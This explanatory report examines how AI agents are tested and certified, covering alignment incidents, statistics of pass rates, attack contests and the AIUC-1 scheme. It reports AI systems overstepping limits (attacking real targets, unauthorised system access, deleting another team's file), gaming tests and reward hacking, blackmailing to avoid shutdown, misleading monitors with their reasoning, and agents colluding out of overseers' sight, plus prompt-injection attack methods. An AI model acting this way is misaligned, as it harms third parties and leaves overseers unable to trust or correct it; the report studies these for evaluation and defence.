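An investigation by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same difficulty. In July 2026, AISI tested Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, in hacking exercises with live internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project while describing the people involved as simulated.

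In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see how common this was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, the newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none.

Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of this large apparent improvement reflects better conduct and how much reflects better test recognition. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it pursues the aims its developers intended) in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. The result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be biased in the opposite direction. Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% of them it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might be more careful with real ones.

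A model that is willing to misbehave in simulations is dangerous, because it can mistake a real situation for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and the models could reach the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues seem right to recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

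They also found that a model's answers don't reliably predict its actions. They replayed the July incident in a simulation, adding evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with 16 pieces of added evidence. Only an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in most runs, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25. Similarly, the refund agent may tell a certifier that it wouldn't pay $400 without approval, even if it would.

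### Training to the test

A model can do misleadingly well on a test without recognising it as one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic. An earlier study had placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and some did. The researchers tried to fix this in Claude Sonnet 4 by training it on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well.

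Training on about 10,000 such examples cut the rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%. But the training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that used other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call it risky because it makes the test less useful as a warning without making the model much safer.

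Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like these, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved far more often than later models such as Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training examples.

The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations they wrote, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These conversations are quite unlike the test, where the AI itself faces the dilemma and must act. This training lowered the test result just as far with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader set of audits. Good test results are therefore much more informative when the training didn't resemble the test.

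Outsiders often don't know what a developer trained on. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether companies' training just taught their models to do well on the published alignment benchmarks. Suppliers could also train agents to do well on conformance suites. If a suite includes a customer who claims that a manager approved $400, a supplier can train on a thousand versions of that scenario. The agent will pass but may still pay a customer who claims to be the manager. A certifier can reduce this risk by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them regularly.

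Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to deceive the regulator, so investigators could look for the code and the people who ordered it. Training, by contrast, may make an AI model behave differently in tests than in use without anyone intending it, even when developers are trying to make the model safer, as Anthropic's researchers were with Sonnet 4. Investigators can't find such a difference by searching the model for a line of code, and a developer's sincere assurance that it never meant to cheat doesn't rule it out.

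### What good behaviour cannot prove

Pratinav Seth and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs draw a general conclusion from problems like these. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that behavioural tests work well for some claims. A tester can measure whether the refund agent treats customers with foreign names worse than others. A tester who sees a model break into a computer also knows that it can. (The absence of a skill is harder to show, because a model might underperform on purpose.)

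Seth and Sankarapu's objection concerns claims that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. A model that hides an objective whenever it is under test leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so evaluators can't use the record to tell them apart. Seth and Sankarapu call assurance "fragile" when an independent party can't reproduce the check, or when the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks and concluded that many presume evidence that outside evaluators can't produce. They checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single entry.

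The argument is correct for a model that hides its objective perfectly. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would pass every test, the chance is still 5% after a thousand passes. But if each test had a 10% chance of catching it, independently of the others, 20 passes would reduce the chance to about 0.6%. The disagreement is largely about how well models can hide and whether the tests are independent. Twenty tests that a model can recognize by the same features may be no more independent than the 80 evaluations of Infineon's chips.

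Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if evaluators began routinely detecting models' hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone. AISI's results for Mythos 5 show that current models don't hide perfectly. The argument supports caution about what a clean test record means more than it supports an end to testing.

### Better tests, monitoring and looking inside

Testers can make tests more realistic and stop announcing them, as the road test did for cars. This is cheap for the refund agent, because the shop can hire people to place real orders and request refunds they shouldn't get, at the cost of a few mistaken payments. Realism is much harder to arrange when the behaviour is dangerous. AISI's July exercises were realistic because they used a real internet connection, which is also how real people became targets. AISI has since tightened its security, but safer tests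 need simulated tools, which models may detect. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replay of the incident because the model so often suspected that it was in a simulation.

Companies can also monitor agents in real use, which avoids relying on tests to predict how they will behave. But monitoring often finds harm only after it has happened, and it can miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for runs in which Claude had reached the internet during a hacking test, and found three incidents. That search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious.

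A model's reasoning can mislead monitors that rely on it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments that the target was simulated. According to AISI, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged the model in one of Anthropic's own incidents, because its reasoning made the actions seem acceptable. A shop can avoid this problem by comparing refunds paid with approvals recorded, since the agent's explanations change neither number.

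Seth and Sankarapu prefer to examine the model's internals. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical test for patterns in the model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another experiment, teams with tools for examining a model's internals did much better at uncovering its hidden objective than a team without access to its data.

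A 1% false-alarm rate is less impressive if deception is rare. If 100 of a million responses were deceptive, a probe with these error rates would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Nearly all the alarms would be false, so someone would need another way to check them. Outside evaluators also rarely get the access they need, and some of the methods are not yet practical on the largest models. A developer might even train to this test too, until the probe's reading looks good but the model behaves as before.

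Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that it may replace one kind of fragile evidence with another. They want three kinds of internal evidence to agree: a probe, an experiment that alters parts of the model to see whether the behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. They propose a voluntary pilot and say governments should demand less ambitious claims if it fails.

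A company can also limit the damage a model does without examining the model's internals. A gate that blocks refunds above $100 works whether or not the model has a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such controls are useful but note that some laws concern the model itself. A limit on losses may be enough for a shop, but it is less reassuring for a model that can write and run its own code, because nobody can list in advance every action to block.

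### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic says in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the models covered are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. This is the kind of claim that Seth and Sankarapu worry about. Anthropic bases it on tests of behaviour, experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and an analysis of how it trained these models. It acknowledges as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than it believes.

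Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report in October for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

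METR thought the risk was low mainly because the model's abilities were limited, so its conclusion can go out of date quickly. If the next model is much more capable, that reason may no longer apply, even if the new model does just as well on every alignment test.

The review was also light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. They say that it redacted nothing and that its comments led only to minor changes that didn't affect their conclusions. Anthropic apparently didn't use its veto to protect itself, since such a critical review was published. But readers can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher one, and a factory in Gujarat with the same power over its auditor's report could have suppressed an honest reading. METR expects different terms for its future reviews after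 Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators.

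## Behavioural tests of AI agents: what the pass rates show

An agent that never notices it is being tested can still pass by luck. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, usually picking each piece at random from several likely ones. Developers can often turn this randomness off, but tiny rounding differences, which depend partly on how busy the server is, can still lead to different actions. A tester therefore has to run the same test many times to estimate how often the agent follows a rule.

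### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose the agent breaks a rule with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds in the next. The chance of seeing no violations in n runs is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

After n clean runs, a tester can ask how large p could be before such a clean record would be surprising. Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

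p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the violation rate. A hundred clean runs support a claim that the rate is below 3%. To support a claim of less than 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 clean runs. If one violation turns up, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim needs about 47,000 runs. (The limit of about 6% behind AGT's 0.00% comes from the same calculation, with 45 attacks.)

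Many test suites are far smaller than this. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of runs has about a 42% chance (0.99⁸⁷) of passing a suite of 87 scenarios, each run once. If the supplier can run the suite three times and report the best result, the chance of a perfect score rises to about 80%, without any change to the agent. A buyer should therefore ask how many attempts came before the pass. If the agent then handles 10,000 tasks a day, each with the same opportunity to break the rule as in the tests, it will break the rule about 100 times a day.

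Software engineers found the limits of testing long before there were AI agents. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody could test flight software long enough to demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that if all we know about a program is that it has run for some period without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for the same period again without failing.

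A shop can accept much weaker guarantees than an airline, and its tests are cheaper. If a run costs 10 cents, 30,000 runs cost $3,000, and the supplier can do them in parallel. Making those runs independent and representative is harder.

### What repetition leaves out

Suppose the tester gets to 30,000 runs by running 300 scenarios 100 times each. This works well if the agent's mistakes are random. But some faults depend entirely on the situation. An agent might always mishandle orders paid for with two cards, and if no scenario contains such an order, the repetitions won't reveal the fault. For faults of this kind, the tester has only 300 independent trials, and the upper limit is 1%, not 0.01%. Even the 1% limit assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the shop's real cases.

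In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) propose a "Trust Certificate" that ties one version of an agent to its test evidence and to a formal list of what it may do. They also had AI models generate 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, and checked how many of 125 regulatory requirements the scenarios tested. Scenarios generated from a structured description of an industry's rules covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around imagined types of customer. The better method still left more than half the requirements untested, and its advantage over simply asking a model for scenarios was not statistically reliable. Running the same scenarios again would not cover more requirements, though adding new ones presumably would.

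### Did reliability rise with capability?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what a single success rate does not show. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding and combining information from the web. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose.

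The success rate over repeated runs depends heavily on whether an agent must succeed once or every time. An agent that succeeds in 80% of independent runs has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. The first figure is relevant to a programmer who can throw away bad attempts, while a shop that pays out money after every run needs the second.

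For consistency of outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails at something is at least predictable. This is one of twelve measures, which they sort into four groups:

| Group | What the measures cover | Results for newer models |
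|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 measures) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix and order of actions, and similar costs | Little improvement, with outcomes still varying between runs |
| Robustness (3) | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the task | Most models cope with faults and new formats, but rewording still throws many of them off |
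| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Confidence is closer to the real success rate, but on GAIA agents are no better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm this does | Violations are markedly rarer |

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways and vary in which one they use.

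The overall reliability score leaves out safety, which improved. Rabanser and colleagues had good reason to exclude it, because an average would make an agent look excellent if it behaved well in 99% of runs and did something catastrophic in the rest. But a reader who sees only that reliability has barely improved might not realise that the newest models broke fewer rules. For a shop with a refund agent, breaking fewer rules matters more than taking the same steps in the same order every time. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violations.

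The τ-bench results come from 26 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24 of the original 50. Like the wrong answer in ACGP's sample vector, these errors could penalise an agent for being right, and every agent's accuracy rose when Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks. With so few tasks, even an agent with no violations in all 130 runs would have an upper limit on its violation rate of about 2% if violations were random slips, and about 11% if they depended on the task. An AI model identified the violations and may have missed some.

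### Attacks that adapt to the agent

Rabanser and colleagues excluded attackers from their study because an attacker breaks the assumption behind the 3/n rule. Unlike ordinary customers, an attacker searches for wording that makes the agent fail and then keeps using it. If one message in a million makes the refund agent issue a refund it shouldn't, 30,000 random tests will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every day and post it online for others.

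An early demonstration came in January 2025 from the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST since renamed. It tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in which an email or document contains hidden instructions for the agent. The strongest attack already in the set succeeded 11% of the time. Expert attackers then studied how this agent behaved and wrote new attacks for it, the strongest of which succeeded 81% of the time. A supplier that reported only the 11% would have been accurate about the published attacks but would have greatly understated what a determined attacker could do.

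The institute also repeated its attacks 25 times, which raised the average success rate across several malicious tasks from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The 80% rate therefore suggests that attacks nearly always failed on some tasks and nearly always succeeded on others, so the average doesn't describe either group well.

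That model is long out of date, but later contests have used the same approach on a much larger scale. The security company Gray Swan ran one with Britain's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, a rate of about 3.4%. The attackers tried to cause 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, and according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, they succeeded at least once against every agent.

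The most recent contest ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of its test results, reports attack success rates per attempt ranging from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with an average of 2.8%. A buyer's choice of model can therefore make each attack many times less likely to succeed. The results don't show how much models have improved since 2025, because the models, the attackers and probably the goals were different.

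A success rate of 0.3% is still not low if an attacker can keep trying. By the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule, 1,000 independent attempts at that rate have about a 95% chance of at least one success, while five attempts have about a 1.5% chance. A shop therefore greatly reduces its risk by blocking an account after five suspicious requests, provided the attacker can't easily open new accounts. Attackers also differ in skill. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants in the November contest succeeded at all, so the average rate overstates the danger from most people and understates it from the best.

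### Gray Swan's cheating rates

An agent can also break rules when nobody is attacking it. One way is reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. For example, if a shop judges its agent by how many complaints are still open after 48 hours, the agent might close them all without replying.

Gray Swan has tested 20 models for this. Its rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of them. Someone asks an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. The agent deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using and finishes without reporting it. Selected results from early December 2026 are:

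| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is less certain. Each variant of a scenario ran only five times, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. With different scenarios, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon might swap places. Agents probably cheat less often in ordinary use than in these tests, because testers choose scenarios that offer a chance to cheat and most ordinary tasks don't. If even a 0.8% rate did carry over, an agent doing 10,000 tasks a day would cheat 80 times a day.

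The ranking also depends on the type of failure. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions, although they cheat more often than OpenAI's. A buyer whose agent reads email from strangers may care more about resistance to hidden instructions than about cheating.

Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private and says it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells testing to AI developers, so it isn't fully independent.

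Cheating also distorts other tests, because an agent that cheats may score as a success. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises and checked all 1,518 transcripts. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Counting only passes without cheating, the success rate was 26.1%. Telling the models in strong terms not to cheat reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models apparently cheated more after a warning, but each model attempted each exercise only once per version of the instructions, so some of those increases could be chance.

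Estimates of cheating also depend on how well the testers look for it. NIST used AI to search transcripts for cheating and had people confirm the cases, but warned that it could have missed some. UK AISI used an AI monitor to find cheating for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and treats its figures as lower bounds for the same reason. If a conformance report gives only the number of passes, readers can't judge how many were genuine.

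### Agents that copy each other's cheating

These figures describe how an agent behaves under test conditions, which often don't include other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments at Harvard Business School on whether agents cheat more after seeing others cheat. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. They were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it, or it could cheat by adding a line that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

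In most of the experiments, the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it accepted or rejected, based only on whether it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

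Agents in teams could see a cheat only because some teammate had cheated on that problem, so the problems themselves might explain part of this gap. Vaid dealt with this by planting cheats in the file and varying how many there were:

| Model | No cheats in the file | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

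Another experiment suggests that one sentence in the instructions explains why the 44% for gpt-5.6-luna is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. When that sentence told lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated. A supplier could therefore pass or fail such a test because of one innocent-looking line in the instructions.

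Rejecting the cheat only partly deterred agents from copying it. When an AI reviewer labelled the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat copied it. The accepted label probably acts as permission, while the code itself shows agents how to pass whatever the label. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if the cheat had no label, with 20% of agents cheating, but much less well if the system had accepted it, with 82% cheating.

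Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' work. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On another, none of the 3,055 submissions involved cheating, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. Copying is therefore not inevitable, and testing can identify models that resist it. But Vaid notes that another team, using different tasks and earlier models, found that Claude copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's model. Vaid didn't test GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is unclear whether its low rate in Gray Swan's scenarios would stay low in a team.

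The experiments cover only programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. But Faisal describes a similar incident outside such experiments, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board to look for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

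### Certifying agents one at a time

Certificates based on testing each agent alone are weak evidence of how the agents will behave together. A certifier who had tested gpt-5.6-luna alone, without the sentence about acceptance, would have reported a violation rate of 7%. With the same rule, the same model cheated almost every time in a team where one cheat had been accepted. The model had not changed, so a buyer who checked only its version number would have thought the certificate still applied.

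Suppose a shop runs several refund agents that share a log of past cases. One of them splits a $400 refund into four payments of $100 to avoid asking for approval, and the payment system accepts them. The other agents can now see in the log that this worked. A certifier can test for this problem by adding such a case to the log and checking whether the agent copies it. Vaid recommends that safety tests let agents see other agents' graded work, and that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests. When an extra line in the file stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%, so most still copied it. Deleting the bad example might work better, but Vaid hasn't tested this.

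Agents can also cause harm together without copying anything. For example, one agent might summarise customers' messages while another decides on refunds. A customer writes that a manager has agreed to $400. The summary reads "manager agreed to $400", and the refund agent, which has instructions to trust internal summaries, pays. The summariser had passed a test of whether its summaries were short and mentioned the amount, and the refund agent had passed a test in which every summary was accurate. Neither test checked whether summaries presented customers' claims as facts.

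Adding a second agent as a reviewer has a similar weakness. Suppose the refund agent makes a bad payment in 1% of cases and the reviewer misses 5% of bad payments. The combined rate is 1 bad payment in 2,000 cases only if the reviewer is no more likely to miss the payments that fooled the refund agent than other bad payments. If both agents use the same model, a message that fools one may well fool the other, and the rate could be close to 1%. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to safety claims based on several separately written versions of a program, because programmers working apart tend to make mistakes in the same places.

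The certifier therefore has to test the combination the shop will use. This soon becomes a lot of work, since ten agents form 45 pairs, and replacing the model in one agent affects nine of those pairs. A certifier can reduce the work by testing only the pairs that exchange messages or share records. A fixed payment gate outside all the agents also helps, because it limits each payment whichever agent requests it.

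### What behavioural tests establish well

Behavioural tests are most useful when they find a failure. Tuan and Sanyal describe a Vietnamese bank that was testing an agent for checking new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two people on the list. Simulated cases showed that the cause was a setting that removed the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank learned much more from the two failures than it would have from a pass rate of 27 out of 29. When an agent acts differently from run to run, the tester should keep the full transcript, because the failure may not recur for hundreds of runs.

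Tests are also useful for comparing systems, as long as each system faces the same scenarios. Many flaws in a test suite affect every system tested, so a comparison can be sound even when the absolute rates are not. Detecting a small difference takes many more runs than detecting a large one. For example, distinguishing a 1% violation rate from a 2% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 2,300 independent runs of each system.

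Regressions, where a change makes the agent worse, are often large enough for a small suite to catch. An agent with a 1% violation rate passes all 87 tests in the suite about 42% of the time. If a new model or a careless edit to the instructions raises the rate to 5%, the agent passes them all only about 1% of the time. A supplier can run the tests overnight after every change. If the supplier also adds a test for each failure that customers report, the suite will catch those failures when they recur, but finding new kinds of failure takes new scenarios.

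## AIUC-1: a private certificate for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. This private certification scheme combines an audit of the supplier's controls with simulated attacks on the agent, repeated every three months. Outsiders do the testing, since a supplier that tests its own agent can choose which results to show.

AIUC describes itself in a press release from KPMG, an accounting firm that holds an AIUC-1 certificate. It says that its founders came from Anthropic and that it developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE. It also says that more than 250 security leaders from large companies, including security chiefs, have joined its consortium. Many of them presumably decide which agents their employers may buy, so they have a reason to want strict requirements.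 However, arc42's *AIUC-1*, a page on a software-quality website, calls the scheme an attempt at a standard.

Certified companies often announce that they are the first of their kind. KPMG is the first of the Big Four accounting firms to be certified. BlackLine, certified in November 2026, calls itself the first certified "agentic financial operations platform" (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

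### Fifty-one requirements in six domains

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the requirements and controls of the July 2026 release. There are 51 active requirements:

| Domain | Requirements | Example | Requirements for quarterly outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another | 0 |
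| Security | 10 | Prevent actions beyond the agent's authority | 1 |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or out-of-scope answers | 3 |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls | 2 |
| Accountability | 15 | Plan for failures and log the agent's activity | 0 |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyber attacks or weapons of mass destruction | 0 |

Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls as "shoulds" and "mays". It treats the mays as supplemental, so its shoulds seem closer to Bradner's MUST than to his SHOULD. At least five whole requirements are also optional, including those for flagging high-risk outputs for human review, monitoring the agent across risk categories, and giving users a way to pause or stop it.

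AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. To address this risk, the supplier restricts which tools the agent can call, sets rate or transaction limits and keeps records of tool calls. Human approval of sensitive actions is supplemental. A shop could therefore get a certificate for an agent that pays $400 refunds without human approval, as long as the shop's own limits allow it.

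### From scoping to certificate

The supplier first chooses which agents to submit. According to an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, such as those with the most sensitive data. AIUC's staff then look for gaps in the supplier's policies, documentation and safeguards, and help to close them. The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks, while a Common Criteria evaluation takes months or years.

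An auditor accredited by AIUC checks the controls. The first was Schellman, an American assessment firm. Sensiba, an accounting firm that also audits for the scheme, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, a review that many SOC 2 customers can't count on. The British Standards Institution describes its part more narrowly. Its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an "Operational Controls Audit" of governance, policies, processes and controls.

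AIUC tests the agent. According to Sensiba, the supplier fixes the weaknesses that the tests reveal, and the auditor then carries out the final audit and sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

Fixing faults before certification is good, but it means the certificate doesn't show how many faults there were. A supplier might fix its agent only for the scenarios the agent failed, so AIUC needs to use new scenarios when it retests. AIUC also partly judges its own advice, because it helps the supplier close gaps and then decides whether to certify.

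### What AIUC tests by running the agent

Six of the 51 requirements call for outside tests of the agent's behaviour at least every three months. One covers attacks, including hidden instructions and simulated malicious tool calls. The others cover harmful answers, out-of-scope answers, made-up facts, unauthorised tool calls, and any other risks the supplier has listed.

For most of the other 45, the evidence is documents, settings, code and logs, plus some conventional security testing. Under the Society domain, the main evidence is the model developer's own test results on cyber attacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This is sensible, since a small supplier of refund agents can't test a model's knowledge of chemical weapons. But it means the certificate adds little to what the developer has already reported on these risks.

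In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the Society and Safety domains, because documentation alone can satisfy requirements in both. He is right about Society, but his warning applies to only part of Safety, because the July 2026 text of AIUC-1 requires outside tests for three of that domain's 12 requirements.

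The number of scenarios is large for agent testing. Fieldguide (2026), which sells certified software to auditors, says certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. AI Era's *AIUC-1* cites more than 2,000 scenarios for UiPath, which sells office automation software.

But the standard sets no minimum number of scenarios and no pass mark. If an agent got through 2,000 independent scenarios without a failure, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate in similar situations below 0.15%. If AIUC accepted a score of 95%, an agent could fail 100 of them and still pass. A buyer can't tell these cases apart without the test report. AIUC tells the FSB that evidence for a high-risk agent may include the acceptance criteria, findings and retests, so it should have no objection when buyers ask for them.

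Under the standard, a supplier whose agent fails a quarterly test should record the result, fix the problem and track how long the fix takes. The standard also has no deadline for the fix and no rule on what happens to the certificate, whereas ACGP suspends a claim at once after a critical fault. AIUC may have stricter rules in its internal procedures. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

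### What UiPath's certificate covers

UiPath received its certificate in March 2026. Schellman, the auditor, says the assessment examined how UiPath's agents interact with systems and data, how they respond to threats, and whether UiPath has suitable governance. Schellman also says the process showed where additional safeguards could help.

No public description of the certificate appears to list the model versions, tools or deployments that the assessors examined. These details matter for UiPath because it sells a platform on which customers build and run their own agents. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to its security chief in TechIntelPro's *UiPath Becomes Founding Contributor to AIUC-1 Security Standard*, so AIUC can't have tested what each of them built. If a shop used the platform to make a refund agent, it would write the instructions, connect the payment tool and set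 the refund limit, and any of these could make the agent unsafe.

AIUC agrees with this in principle. It told the FSB that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a particular use of the product is properly configured and controlled. A shop could still reasonably prefer a certified platform, because many attacks exploit weaknesses that every customer's agent shares, but it would also need to test its own refund agent.

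### One company with four roles

Zeltser has three main objections to the scheme's structure. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which agent, tools and data to submit. The supplier also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Most importantly, AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents. It also accredits the auditors, whereas an outside body can accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who argues that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step.

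The objection about scope is the easiest to answer. AIUC has already proposed a definition of "AI agent" to the FSB and could put it in the standard. It could also list the model version, tools and permissions on every certificate.

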